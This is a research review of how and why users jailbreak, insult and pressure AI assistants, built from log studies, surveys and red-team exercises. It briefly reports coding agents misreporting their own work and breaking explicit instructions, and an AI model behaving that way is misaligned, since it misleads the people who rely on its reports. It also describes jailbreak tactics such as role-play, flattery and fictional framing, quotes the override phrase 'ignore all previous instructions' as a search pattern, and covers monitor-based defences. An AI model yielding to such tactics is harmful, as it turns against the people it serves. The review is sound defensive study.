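Zeng and colleagues looked for hostility in 1.5 million user messages in two ways. They wrote search patterns to find hostility towards the assistant, covering eight kinds of wording such as "you're useless" and "ignore all previous instructions". They also used the dataset's labels from OpenAI's moderation system, and counted a message as harassment if it had a harassment or hate label. Those labels mark toxic text whoever it is about.

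The two methods mostly flagged different messages. The patterns flagged 31,755 and the harassment labels 16,484, but only 3,240 messages were in both groups. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.12.

The researchers then had another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge samples of the flagged messages.

| What flagged the message | Share of sampled flags that were genuine |
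|---|---|
| Jailbreak patterns | 82.4% |
| Sexual pressure | 73.1% |
| Threats | 49.3% |
| False claims of authority | 39.1% |
| Insults | 30.0% |
| Aggressive demands | 16.5% |
| Profanity | 11.5% |
| Identity-based hate | 1.3% |
| Harassment label and a search pattern | 35.0% aimed at the assistant |
| Harassment label only | 8.1% aimed at the assistant |

Many false alarms came from role-play and erotic fiction. The patterns for demands also caught harmless prompts that asked for a "yes or no" answer. Combining the last two rows suggests that only about 13% of messages labeled as harassment were aimed at the assistant. The comparison between models relies on those labels.

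After correcting for false alarms, the researchers estimate that 0.90% of user messages mistreated the assistant, down from 3.0% before the correction. The true figure could be much higher. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detection method had flagged and found mistreatment in four. Those 29 came from a small part of the data, and the four were sexual or role-play prompts rather than insults. But if even 5% of all unflagged messages contained mistreatment, the missed cases would far outnumber the ones detected.

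Friendly jailbreakers are especially easy to miss. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined messages from the same site that had led to positive feedback from the user. Many were jailbreaks in which the user praised the model to encourage it to carry out a harmful task. A developer who searched the logs for anger would mistake these attackers for satisfied users.

### Why some models receive more harassment

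Among the 24 models with enough data, the share of conversations containing harassment ranged from 0.54% for Anthropic's first Claude model to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model. One possible explanation for the higher rate is that FastChat-T5 provoked its users.

Zeng and colleagues counted harassment in a user's first message as selection and harassment after a reply as elicitation. First-message harassment ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across models, while harassment after a reply ranged only from 0.34% to 2.26%. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) was 1.14 for first messages and 0.44 for later ones. Some people pasted the same opening many times, but the first-message coefficient was still 0.88 after duplicates were removed.

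In the published figures, FastChat-T5 is the only model whose harassment rate for whole conversations reached 7.03%. A model's rate for whole conversations can't be lower than its rate for first messages, so the highest first-message rate must also be FastChat-T5's. So in about 97% of its conversations with harassment, the user's first message contained some. Changing the model's manner would have had almost no effect on those first messages, unless it had also changed who came to the site to use the model or what they expected.

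The test has two weaknesses. The data don't show who chose their model, so the test can't distinguish users who went to a particular model because they were hostile from users who wrote hostile prompts with that model in mind. Also, only about 13% of the harassment labels mark an attack on the assistant, so the test mostly shows that some models attracted people who wanted toxic text. It provides less evidence about where insults come from.

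Harassment after a reply still varied almost sevenfold between models, so an assistant's manner may have an effect. But some of those users had been hostile from the start, and the models also differed greatly in how often they gave useless answers. The logs can't show how much of the remaining variation is due to each cause.

The Reddit experiment by Foote and colleagues shows how a change in who chooses to talk to a chatbot can look like an effect of its tone, even when researchers control the chatbot. Halfway through, the researchers made their bots more casual and less focused on the comment that moderators had removed, because users were finding them condescending. They also softened the invitation to talk. The share of conversations with hostility fell from 29% to 11%, but the share of people who accepted the invitation also fell, from 20% to 9%.

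Selection alone could explain the whole improvement. Out of every 100 people invited, about 20 accepted the blunter invitation, and at a rate of 29% about six of them would be hostile. About nine accepted the gentler one, of whom one would be hostile. If five of the 11 people who accepted only the blunter invitation were hostile, the new tone need not have calmed anybody. People who respond only when confronted might well be hostile that often. The condescension probably also irritated users, since they complained about it, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall in hostility it explains.

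### What follows an apology

Zeng and colleagues examined 721,020 user replies to an assistant. Hostility was more common after an apology than after other messages, though the great majority of apologies drew none. The search patterns flagged 3.16% of replies to apologies and 1.66% of other replies, while the moderation labels flagged 1.73% and 0.64%.

The search patterns themselves create part of the first gap. The ones for aggressive demands include "stop apologizing" and "don't say sorry", which people have little reason to write unless the assistant has just apologised. This isn't the main explanation, because the gap remained when the researchers dropped the three least accurate categories, including aggressive demands. The rate was then 1.40% after an apology and 0.56% otherwise.

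Judging by how common each category is in the data, around nine in ten of the stricter measure's flags are jailbreak prompts or sexual requests. After an apology, the user is therefore often pressing for something, so the finding is relevant to how many attempts each attacker makes as well as to insults.

The researchers used a statistical model to try to rule out other explanations. They report odds ratios, where 1 means no association and 1.5 means the odds of a hostile message are 50% higher after an apology.

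| What the comparison holds constant | Search patterns | Moderation labels |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, hedging, the reply's length, the stage and length of the conversation | 1.56 | 2.19 |
| The same, plus whether the user had already been hostile | 1.25 | 1.64 |

Much of the association thus comes from users who were already hostile before the apology, but some of it remains. An association also remained when the researchers excluded every case in which the assistant had refused, or every conversation with a jailbreak prompt. When they analysed each model separately, hostility was more likely after an apology in 20 of 23 models, and the link was statistically reliable in 13.

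These results don't show that apologies cause hostility. An assistant usually apologises because it has failed or because the user has just complained, and either could lead to an angry message even without an apology. The statistical model doesn't account for how bad the failure was. The data also have no user identifiers, which rules out comparing the same person's reactions to different replies.

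More than half of the genuine apologies came with a refusal or no useful answer. Zeng and colleagues suspect a loop in which models apologise to placate users instead of fixing the problem, but they say that only an experiment could establish this. The tyre-change experiment comes closest, because it randomly assigned people to an apologetic or a polite chatbot, and people abused the apologetic one more. But the apologetic chatbot's messages were also self-deprecating, unlike most apologies.

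### How apologetic models can receive less hostility

Comparing whole models gives the opposite result. Models that apologised more often received less harassment after their replies, with a correlation of −0.47. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 24 models, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.74 to −0.08.

An invented example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose two assistants each send 1,000 replies. Assistant A is well trained, makes few mistakes, and declines politely when it can't help. Assistant B is worse at the job and rarely apologizes.

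| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Apologies | 200 | 100 |
| Hostile messages after an apology | 4 (2%) | 6 (6%) |
| Other replies | 800 | 900 |
| Hostile messages after other replies | 8 (1%) | 27 (3%) |
| All hostile messages | 12 (1.2%) | 33 (3.3%) |

Users of both assistants are hostile twice as often after an apology, because the assistants apologise when a conversation is going badly. Yet assistant A apologises twice as often as B and receives about a third as much hostility, because it gives users less to be angry about.

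The figures would look the same if the apologies themselves had no effect. They therefore don't support making B apologise more, as the two totals alone might suggest, or stopping A from apologising, as what follows apologies might suggest on its own.

Zeng and colleagues think that apologetic models are generally better trained, so they frustrate people less and attract calmer users. The claim about calmer users is doubtful. If it were true, apologetic models should also have received less harassment in first messages, but the correlation there was only 0.05.

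### When jailbreaks and insults arrive

Attempts to control the assistant and outbursts against it change differently over the course of a conversation. Zeng and colleagues tracked both over the first twelve user messages. Their "coercive" group is mostly jailbreak prompts and demands, and their "affective" group is mostly swearing, insults and threats. In the figures below, the affective value for the second message is calculated from the rise they report.

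| Share of messages flagged | First message | Second | Twelfth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | 1.14% | 0.53% | 0.74% |
| Affective | 0.84% | about 0.77% | 1.25% |

Coercive messages were most common at the start of conversations, which fits people arriving with a prompt they had prepared or copied. Copying was common, since the 6,403 messages with jailbreak patterns contained only 2,199 different texts. Affective messages became more frequent as conversations went on. Among conversations with at least twelve user messages, the affective rate rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth, so the increase isn't just because angry people have longer conversations.

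The evidence that insults build up is weaker than it looks, because most flags in the affective group are for profanity and only about one in nine of those was genuine. Role-play that grows cruder could also produce some of the rise. The coercive group has false alarms too, mainly among the demands, but its jailbreak patterns were usually right.

Developers can reduce coercive messages only to a limited extent by changing the tone of replies, because many are sent before the assistant has replied. Conversations on the site averaged fewer than two user messages, so opening messages made up 52% of the total. Going by the published rates, they also made up about two-thirds of the coercive messages. If a better tone prevented half of the remaining third, coercive messages would fall by only a sixth. A filter on opening messages could reach many more of them.

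About half of the affective flags were also in opening messages, so even swearing is not always a response to what the assistant has said.

These limits are less strict than they seem because an opening message may not be a person's first contact with the assistant. If someone gets a cold refusal, searches for a jailbreak and pastes it into a new chat, they would appear in the logs to have arrived with it. Logs that link conversations by account could show how often this happens. An assistant's reputation may also affect what people try first, because users who have heard that a persona is easy to persuade may come prepared to try.

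### Trolls and abusers on Microsoft's Zo

Some older logs follow individual users. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) describes Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that ran from 2016 to 2019 with the persona of a hip 21-year-old woman. Zo retrieved most of its replies from a huge index of online conversations. A team read the complete, anonymised logs of 2,000 users from Zo's first year and sorted the users by their main reason for talking to it.

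Excluding users who lost interest almost at once, about 16% were trolls and about 4% were abusers. (One table in the paper gives 10.1% for abusers, but the groups would then add up to 105%.) The team chose the sample to cover a range of platforms and behaviour, so these aren't the shares among all of Zo's users. The categories are also blurry, as the first three judges agreed on only 20% of the users, and 30% needed six or seven judges.

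Trolls wanted to trick Microsoft's chatbot Zo into saying something offensive that they could post online to embarrass the company. Abusers wanted to let off steam or feel superior. The trolls tried one sensitive subject after another until they found a weak spot, and some mixed in pleasant small talk, possibly to gain the bot's trust. They worked at avoiding Zo's automatic blocks, so they triggered fewer of them than the angriest abusers did.

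Zo's conversations with abusive users give reason to doubt that a bot's tone can calm them. Some users began innocently, became abusive at the slightest provocation and ignored Zo's attempts to apologise. Others mostly cursed, often in capitals. Zo could give users a timeout, during which it stopped replying, but this usually made the second group angrier, and they kept cursing while it was silent. Brinkman and Grudin give no count of these cases and had no comparison group, so the same people might have cursed for just as long without a timeout. Still, the pattern is a reason to measure how users behave after a timeout rather than assume it calms them.

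Some users who wanted sexual conversation took the chatbot Zo's refusals as an invitation to persist. When Zo deflected them, they treated it as a "tsundere", a type of character in Japanese fiction who is cold or hostile at first and warms up later.

Zo also faced an organised attack. Over six days, more than 900 people from the message boards 4chan and 8chan sent it almost 200,000 messages and shared the tricks that worked. Earlier in 2016, trolls had forced Microsoft to withdraw its chatbot Tay within sixteen hours, and Zo's monitors first noticed the new attack when many messages began to mention Tay. A gentler or firmer tone would probably have made little difference, because the attackers wanted to force a second Microsoft chatbot offline. Microsoft stopped them with human monitors and real-time blocking tools.

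### Cleverbot and the bots in ConvAbuse

Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021), in *What's to bullying a bot?*, analysed 283 conversations with Cleverbot, an online chatbot that has talked to the public since 2008. They found more verbal aggression and more sexual comments when Cleverbot behaved more like a human. This seems to contradict the experiments in which a humanlike manner made the abuse milder or had no effect.

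One possible explanation is that abuse makes Cleverbot behave in a more humanlike way. It answers by looking up what people typed in similar situations in the past, so someone who insults it may get a real person's retort. Keijsers and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions because they did not vary how humanlike the bot was.

*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) compared three very different systems. At least three trained annotators rated each of 6,837 user messages and saw the preceding turns, so their labels are more reliable than a keyword search.

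| System | Purpose | Years | Ratings that marked abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alana v2 | Social chat on Amazon's Alexa | 2017–2018 | 27.2% |
| ELIZA | An imitation psychotherapist from 1966, put online | 2002–2007 | 21.2% |
| CarbonBot | Selling carbon offsets for flights | 2019–2020 | 6.7% |

The researchers used offensive keywords to pick many of the messages from Alana and ELIZA, but included everything from CarbonBot. Only CarbonBot's figure resembles an everyday rate, and it comes from a single small system. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that chatty personas attract four times as much abuse as businesslike ones.

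Sexual harassment made up about 40% of the abuse, sexism 19%, and attacks on the system's intelligence 12%. Alana, which had a female voice as well as a female name, received more sexual harassment than the other two systems.

In *ConvAbuse*, 92% of the abuse was aimed at the system itself, compared with roughly 13% of the harassment labels in the Chatbot Arena data. Some of this difference may come from the labeling, since human annotators who see the context can judge the target of abuse better than an automatic classifier can. But people's aims have probably changed too. ELIZA could not write a racist story, so users had no reason to ask it for one, and an offensive message to it was more likely to be an insult. Much of the offensive text sent to language models is a request. Findings about abuse of the older bots may therefore describe a smaller part of what users do today.

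### Logs from later systems

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analyzed WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that the models' replies became somewhat less toxic in June 2023, which they attribute to an update, while the toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same. If users' hostility depended heavily on what the models wrote, it would probably have changed too. However, the update may have changed what the models agreed to write without changing their tone.

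Creo and colleagues also report that jailbreaks were no more complex than ordinary conversations, which would mean that attackers don't need much skill. But they counted a conversation as a jailbreak if the user's messages were toxic, whatever the user was trying to do. A long, polite and ingenious attack would be in their "normal" group, so we can't tell from this finding how hard attackers try.

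Refusals appear to provoke fewer visible complaints than bad answers do. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports that people mostly gave feedback when an answer was unsatisfactory, and that refusals made up about 2.5% of the responses examined from Chatbot Arena and under 1% of those from WildChat. It also found that messages that led to negative feedback were slightly more toxic than others on Chatbot Arena but not in WildChat, which is another reason to be careful about applying the Chatbot Arena results elsewhere.

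The most recent logs come from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions up to September 2026 from developers who agreed to share them. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. So people object to an assistant's work far more often than the Chatbot Arena users insulted their assistants, and an objection is a poor sign of hostility.

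Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what the objections were about in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, using 20,574 sessions that include an earlier release of the same data. In 38% of the 16,118 problems they identified, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. In 27% it had misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for instance by saying that a task had succeeded when it hadn't. A problem could fall into more than one category. Some of the broken instructions concerned manner, such as a request to stop asking for confirmation, but the complaints were mostly about what the agent did.

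Neither team measured insults or jailbreak attempts, and their data would be a poor test of persona's effect anyway. When Tang and colleagues could identify the model, it was nearly always one of Anthropic's Claude models, so there was too little variety to compare users of different models.

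## What people who jailbreak or insult assistants say about their reasons

Logs record what users typed but rarely why they typed it. The same jailbreak prompt could come from a bored student, a novelist or a fraudster, and a change in the assistant's tone might affect each of them differently. Researchers have asked users about their motives in several surveys and one interview study, but did not ask in any of them whether the assistant's manner had made a difference.

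### Ordinary users who try to get round a refusal

Grosse and Ebert ran the best survey of jailbreaking. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 UK adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and found 1,166 who used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week. After removing incomplete and careless responses, they analysed the responses of 906 of them.

Of the 906, 351 said that a chatbot had intentionally refused them something. Grosse and Ebert asked only this group whether they had ever tried to get the refused answer anyway. A total of 231 had, 114 of them once and 117 several times. That is about a quarter of the regular users. (The paper also gives a figure of 28%, which leaves out 72 people whose answers about refusals it doesn't report.)

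The same 231 people make up two-thirds of those who had noticed a refusal. This share is more relevant to tone, because the wording of a refusal can only influence people who receive one. But the wish to jailbreak may come before any refusal, since someone who sets out to test a chatbot's limits will be refused along the way. The share therefore can't show that refusals cause jailbreaking. It also can't show how likely a user is to resist any one refusal, because the question covered everything a person had ever done.

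The survey's wording also excludes attackers who were never refused and includes people who only reworded a harmless question. The first group could be large, since Zeng and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts are most common in opening messages. The survey could therefore overstate or understate the attempt rate, a, and it provides very little evidence of how many people ask for anything dangerous. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" describes most cases better than "jailbreaking".

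People gave three main reasons, in almost equal numbers, and could choose more than one.

| Reason for trying | People | Share of the 231 |
|---|---|---|
| To explore the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries | 129 | 56% |
| Fun or entertainment | 121 | 52% |
| To obtain the information they wanted | 120 | 52% |

Nearly half of the jailbreakers chose more than one reason. The published totals are consistent only if 126 people chose one reason, 65 chose two, 38 chose all three, and two gave only a reason of their own. The paper reports that 191 chose one reason, but that is the sum of the first two groups. About half of the jailbreakers did not include wanting the information among their reasons.

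The list of options probably shaped these results. Grosse and Ebert began with two motives and added exploring boundaries because people testing the questionnaire suggested it. It became the most popular answer. The list had no option for being annoyed at a refusal or feeling unfairly treated, so people could mention these only by writing them in. Both written answers in the paper describe a refusal that seemed mistaken. One person was writing a book that needed a gory scene, and the other said that the chatbot had misread the request and "I was doing nothing wrong". We can't tell from the survey how many others felt the same way.

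Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried jailbreaking (168 of 520 men, or 32%, compared with 60 of 380 women, or 16%). Men may also have received more refusals, but the paper doesn't report refusals by gender. People who felt more confident with chatbots jailbroke more often, as did very new and very long-standing users. However, when such traits were combined in a regression, none of them predicted jailbreaking, which is surprising given the size of the gender gap. Motives did not differ reliably between men and women or between age groups.

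### People who attack models as a hobby or a job

More committed attackers describe similar motives. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who deliberately made language models misbehave. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each of them to suggest others. The participants included staff at Microsoft and Google, academics, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men, partly because only four of the twelve women and non-binary people the researchers approached agreed to take part.

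Most participants attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another described getting absorbed for an hour or two in something he had not planned to try. Many also worried about what the technology might do, and one wanted to show the public that OpenAI did not have its models under control. Some had outside incentives, such as a job in security research, the hope of getting one, or attention on social media. One participant's post of a comic ChatGPT poem had reached about 100,000 people.

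Hobbyists often judged success by whether they made the model obey, so they could stop after one satisfying answer. Professionals were looking for ways the model could fail and had a reason to continue after finding one. Most participants other than the professionals estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Their methods included persuasion, fictional settings, role-play and unusual ways of writing a request.

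The participants most often described the model as a fortress, with walls to get around or guards to slip past. They also described it as an object to push into a corner, a material to bend and, less often, a captive or servant. Someone who thinks of an assistant as a wall has little reason to care how kindly it refuses. But these were figures of speech from people describing a new hobby, and a warm or insulting reply might still affect them without their realizing it.

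Inie and colleagues describe this activity as non-malicious, but their study had little chance of finding malice. They recruited people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. The interviews are good evidence that many skilled attackers mean no harm, but they don't show how common such people are among all attackers.

### Who insults chatbots

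Estimates of how many people insult chatbots vary widely. Bitkom's *Duzen oder siezen, loben oder schimpfen?* (2024) reports a telephone survey of 1,005 people in Germany. Of those who had used an AI chatbot, 6% admitted to insulting one (9% of men and 3% of women). Only about 460 respondents had used AI, so the 6% represents fewer than 30 people.

Cawley (2026) reports a much higher figure for the United States in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, where a third of chatbot users had reportedly sworn at or insulted one. The figure comes from the company Searchable, which analysed millions of anonymous messages from September 2025 to September 2026, according to 葉 (2026) in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*. Men swore more than women, and people aged 35 to 44 swore more than those aged 18 to 24.

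In Searchable's analysis, 52% of hostile messages came after the chatbot had ignored instructions, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% followed a refusal on safety grounds or a lecture. Searchable doesn't explain how it obtained the messages or decided what caused each outburst, so these percentages are only a rough guide to why people become hostile. They are consistent with the experiments in which errors set off most of the aggression.

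Some people may insult chatbots because they tend to be abusive in general. Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela (2018), in *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, studied tweets to Bina48 and Sophia, two humanlike robots with Twitter accounts. They selected 20 people who had written something abusive to one of the robots and 20 who had written something harmless, then read the 50 tweets each person had posted closest in time to that message. On average, 15% of the first group's other tweets were abusive, compared with 3% of the second group's.

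Strait and colleagues suggest that the people who abused the robots may have hostile personalities, or may have been in a bad mood that also affected their other tweets at the time. Comparing tweets from several months earlier could help separate these explanations. Even the people who abused the robots wrote nothing abusive in 85% of their tweets on average, so a hostile person isn't hostile to every target. The robots were also public curiosities that did nothing useful for these people, whereas someone who swears at an assistant is often trying to get work done.

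Riquel and colleagues found in their experiment with a faulty chatbot that impulsiveness matters too. In *Exploring the influence of user characteristics on verbal aggression towards social chatbots*, Chin and Yi (2025) had 33 people use a chatbot on Telegram for ten days. Gender, a computer-related degree and a tendency to see the chatbot as human affected participants' moral emotions, such as guilt, and their opinion of its abilities. These results are harder to apply because they concern feelings and opinions, and because any comparison between subgroups depends on a few people.

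Participants who used offensive language found the chatbot less capable, helpful and likeable. Chin and Yi treat the language as the cause of the lower ratings, but it is equally possible that people swear at a chatbot because they already think it is useless.

Seeing a chatbot as human may also encourage users to say offensive things to it about others. In *Use of offensive language in human-artificial intelligence chatbot interaction*, Park, Jang and colleagues (2021) reported a national survey of 645 people. Those who saw chatbots as more humanlike were more likely to use offensive words about ethnic groups, political parties and acquaintances they disliked. They may have been treating the chatbot as someone to complain to.

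The same survey suggests that no single response to swearing will please everyone. People with strong moral ideals liked chatbots to intervene, while those who doubted that moral rules are universal preferred a more passive response.

A few people may want to dominate the assistant. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* studied the reasons people gave for using Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters.

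One motive listed in this 2026 study is dominating the characters to feel powerful and in control. Unlike someone who loses their temper, a user with this motive may start the conversation intending to be cruel.

### What people may leave out

Self-reports depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Grosse and Ebert kept their survey anonymous to encourage honesty, but a person who had used a chatbot to plan a fraud would still have little reason to say so. The German and American figures for insults may differ partly because one comes from asking people about their behaviour and the other from reading their messages. The studies also covered different years and defined insults differently, and many people who swear at a chatbot might not call it an insult.

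People may also be wrong about their reasons. Someone who remembers bypassing a refusal "for fun" may have forgotten that the refusal included an irritating lecture. Asking users a short question right after a refusal would rely less on memory, and a developer could add such a question to a randomised test of refusal tones.

### Which users a change of tone could reach

Nobody has tested whether tone affects people differently depending on why they jailbreak or insult an assistant, so what follows is inferred from these motives and the experiments described earlier.

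People who want information for an ordinary purpose should be the easiest to influence. They don't want to fight the assistant and would probably stop pushing if they got something useful. Sympathy alone won't satisfy a novelist who wants a gory scene, but an offer to write a less graphic one might. Warmth should help mainly by making the refusal sound less like an accusation. A cold refusal with the same offer might work almost as well.

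Someone who wants information to cause harm still wants it after a kind refusal. They could ask more often if they take the assistant's warmth as a sign that it might give in. If the assistant is cold, they could switch to another model sooner, which would reduce attempts on this assistant without making anyone safer.

People who want entertainment can enjoy the reply itself. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed asked for a fight scene between two fictional characters and got a story in which they discussed their feelings and hugged. He found it funnier than what he had asked for. A persona that is playful and expressive, or one that becomes indignant, may therefore attract more of these users. A brief, even-tempered refusal gives them less to enjoy, whether it is warm or cold. The Reddit bots that Foote and colleagues tested never responded angrily to people who tried to demean or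 manipulate them, but the study had no angrier bot for comparison.

Tone probably matters less to people who are testing limits. They want to find out what the assistant will refuse, so an assistant that refuses a request and then accepts a slightly different wording gives them a reason to continue. Consistent refusals would probably discourage them more than a friendly or stern tone would, though a stern refusal could make the test more appealing to someone who enjoys a challenge.

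Professionals and people worried about AI risks attack assistants to find evidence of a weakness, and they have that reason whether the assistant is warm or cold. People who want attention online may even prefer to attack a warm assistant, because a screenshot of an assistant saying something vile is more striking when the assistant is cheerful than when it is cold.

Most insults seem to come from frustrated users, and a considerate response to a mistake could calm some of them. Changing how the assistant refuses would help much less. If Searchable's figures are right, even preventing every outburst after a refusal or lecture would remove only 8% of hostile messages.

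Users who enjoy feeling powerful may find a submissive or hurt-sounding assistant rewarding, so a calm one should appeal to them less. People who are abusive everywhere will probably change least, but a considerate reply is more likely to help someone who is only in a bad mood.

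## What red-team exercises and prize games show

A red-team exercise could test these guesses by randomly assigning each attacker to a warm, formal or cold version of the same model. The researchers would record how many times each person tried, how long they kept going, what tactics they used and how often they succeeded. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

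Several studies have varied an assistant's tone without measuring how hard users tried to break or manipulate it. *Personalized to Persuade* randomly gave 407 people in the UK a warm or a neutral assistant, confirmed that they noticed the difference, and measured trust and reliance. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) gave ChatGPT's voice mode either a "delightful, spirited, and captivating" personality or a "formal, composed, and efficient" one, and studied the effects on users' wellbeing. Participants in these studies had no reason to attack the assistant.

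*I Want to Break Free!* (2024) tested attackers against targets with different manners, but both were language models. One model played a prisoner trying to persuade a guard, who could be respectful or abusive. When the prisoner's goal was to escape, it usually didn't ask the guard to let it out. That may reflect the model's training more than any judgement about its chances, so the result is a poor guide to what human attackers would do.

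### What red teaming can measure

Red teaming can show how many attempts each person makes (n) and which approaches they choose. It can't measure the attempt rate (a), because the organisers tell or pay everyone to attack.

Organisers even partly shape which approach people choose. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), participants used a card listing six kinds of strategy to try to make AI systems express biases about groups they belonged to. An early success can also make later attempts more likely to work. Participants struggled at first but improved quickly after their first success, then reused what had worked. One used role-play in five of eight attacks, changing only the roles.

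### Harder targets and larger prizes

The best recent figures on attack effort come from OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini to follow its developer's instructions over a user's when the two conflict. They then paid 127 remote workers in the United States to try to make the model break rules such as keeping a PIN secret or never using a banned word. The workers attacked the original model, the retrained one, or the retrained one with a monitor, a second copy of the model that checked its answers.

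For each worker assigned to a particular model and type of rule, OpenAI added $30 to a bounty, which it split among those who succeeded. The last column below shows each winner's share, estimated from the success rates.

| Target | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks with a success | Bounty per winner (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 271 | 32.8 | 36.2% | $80 |
| Hardened model | 265 | 52.4 | 11.7% | $260 |
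| Hardened model with monitor | 268 | 43.1 | 7.1% | $420 |

People made 60% more attempts on the hardened model than on the original. Part of this increase occurs because people can stop once they succeed, so an easy target gets fewer attempts even if everyone is equally willing to persist.

Early stopping probably doesn't explain the whole increase in attempts. People probably also persisted for longer against the hardened model, although the paper gives no margins of error for its averages. If every success against the original model came on the first try, the workers who failed must have averaged about 51 attempts. Equally persistent workers would then have averaged about 45 attempts against the hardened model, fewer than the actual 52. If instead each try had the same chance of working, they would have averaged only about 39.

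Under the second assumption, the extra persistence raised the success rate against the hardened model by about a third, from about 9% to 12%, which was still far below the rate against the original model. A persona that made attackers that much more persistent could raise the success rate against a well-defended assistant by a similar amount.

The exercise can't show whether people persisted because the task was harder or because the prize was bigger, since each winner gets a larger share when fewer people succeed. Guo and colleagues designed the bounty this way to make workers try hard on hard tasks. Workers may not have known how many others had succeeded, but they could guess that a difficult target would have few winners.

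Adding the monitor made success even rarer and raised the likely prize, yet people made fewer attempts than on the hardened model alone. This fits the theory that effort rises with difficulty until success seems impossible, then falls. But this is only one comparison, and some tasks are missing from the averages. The plan was for each of the 127 workers to attack ten combinations of model and rule, which would have made 1,270 tasks, but the published figures cover 804. If workers abandoned the tasks that seemed hopeless, the averages could overstate how long people persisted.

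Nobody deliberately varied the assistant's tone. The training lowered a score for how much users would like the model's style, from 0.46 to 0.40, so its manner may have changed a little too.

A similar exercise could test tone at roughly the same cost. Organisers would give the same model a warm, formal or cold system prompt and pay the same bounty for each success. If the standard deviation of attempts per task is about as large as the average, 270 tasks per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter in average attempts. The exercise would need more tasks than that, because each worker does several and some people are persistent whatever they attack.

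### An evasive model in 2022

An earlier exercise at Anthropic did compare models with different manners, though it wasn't designed to test manner. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, randomly assigned 324 American crowdworkers to four types of model without telling them which they had:

- a plain language model that had seen one example of a conversation;
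- a model that had seen 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- a model that wrote 16 replies, of which the system kept the two that another model scored as least harmful;
- a model trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless.

The third type was the hardest to attack, and the researchers noticed that it tended to be evasive. Its guarded manner may not be the reason, because choosing the least harmful of 16 replies would reduce successful attacks even if attackers didn't care how the replies sounded. The largest model trained with human feedback also scored about as well as the third type on an automatic measure of harmlessness. Attackers rated themselves less successful against the evasive model, but people who reviewed a sample of conversations with two other models often disagreed about what counted as success.

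The main results compare how successful the attacks were, not how persistent the workers were. Persistence would have been hard to interpret anyway, because most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, however long they took. The researchers asked for about four turns per conversation, and most lasted between one and four. Some workers saved time by reusing a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another, and they might have stopped early with any persona.

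The exercise also provides no evidence about insults, because workers who lost patience with the evasive model had already been instructed to avoid obvious profanity.

About 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, so an average over all attacks would describe these few people much better than a typical participant. A test of personas would have to compare people rather than attacks, because otherwise one very active worker could make the warm version look much more heavily attacked than the cold one.

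### How instructions change the result

Results from different red-team exercises, including counts of attempts, are hard to compare because the organisers ask for different things. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, 38 of which used human attackers. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and incentives included fixed pay, prize money and appeals to help make AI safer.

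To test the effect of wording, researchers rewrote the instructions from five real red-team exercises, including Anthropic's, into 45 versions that named different harms at different levels of detail. A language model used each version to write 100 attacks, which the researchers ran against five other models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a broad or very specific kind of harm than when they named something in between. Short and long instructions also did better than medium-length ones. Examples were associated with more success and explicit definitions of harm with less.

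These attackers were models, which are very sensitive to wording, so people might react differently. But the finding is a good reason to give every participant in a test of tone identical instructions. Telling one group to attack "our friendly assistant Sophie" and another to attack "the system" would change the task as well as the persona. An instruction to be creative or polite could also hide the differences in behaviour that the researchers wanted to measure.

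### Freysa and Aegis

In some games, people try to talk a character into breaking its rules. Players choose to take part, so they may resemble hobbyist jailbreakers more than paid workers do. However, they usually all face the same character.

Freysa was a game launched in November 2024 in which an AI character guarded a pot of money. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and whoever persuaded it to transfer the money won. Willison reports in *0xfreysa/agent* that 195 people sent 482 messages before one of them won about $45,000. The price of a message rose to $444.36 during the game.

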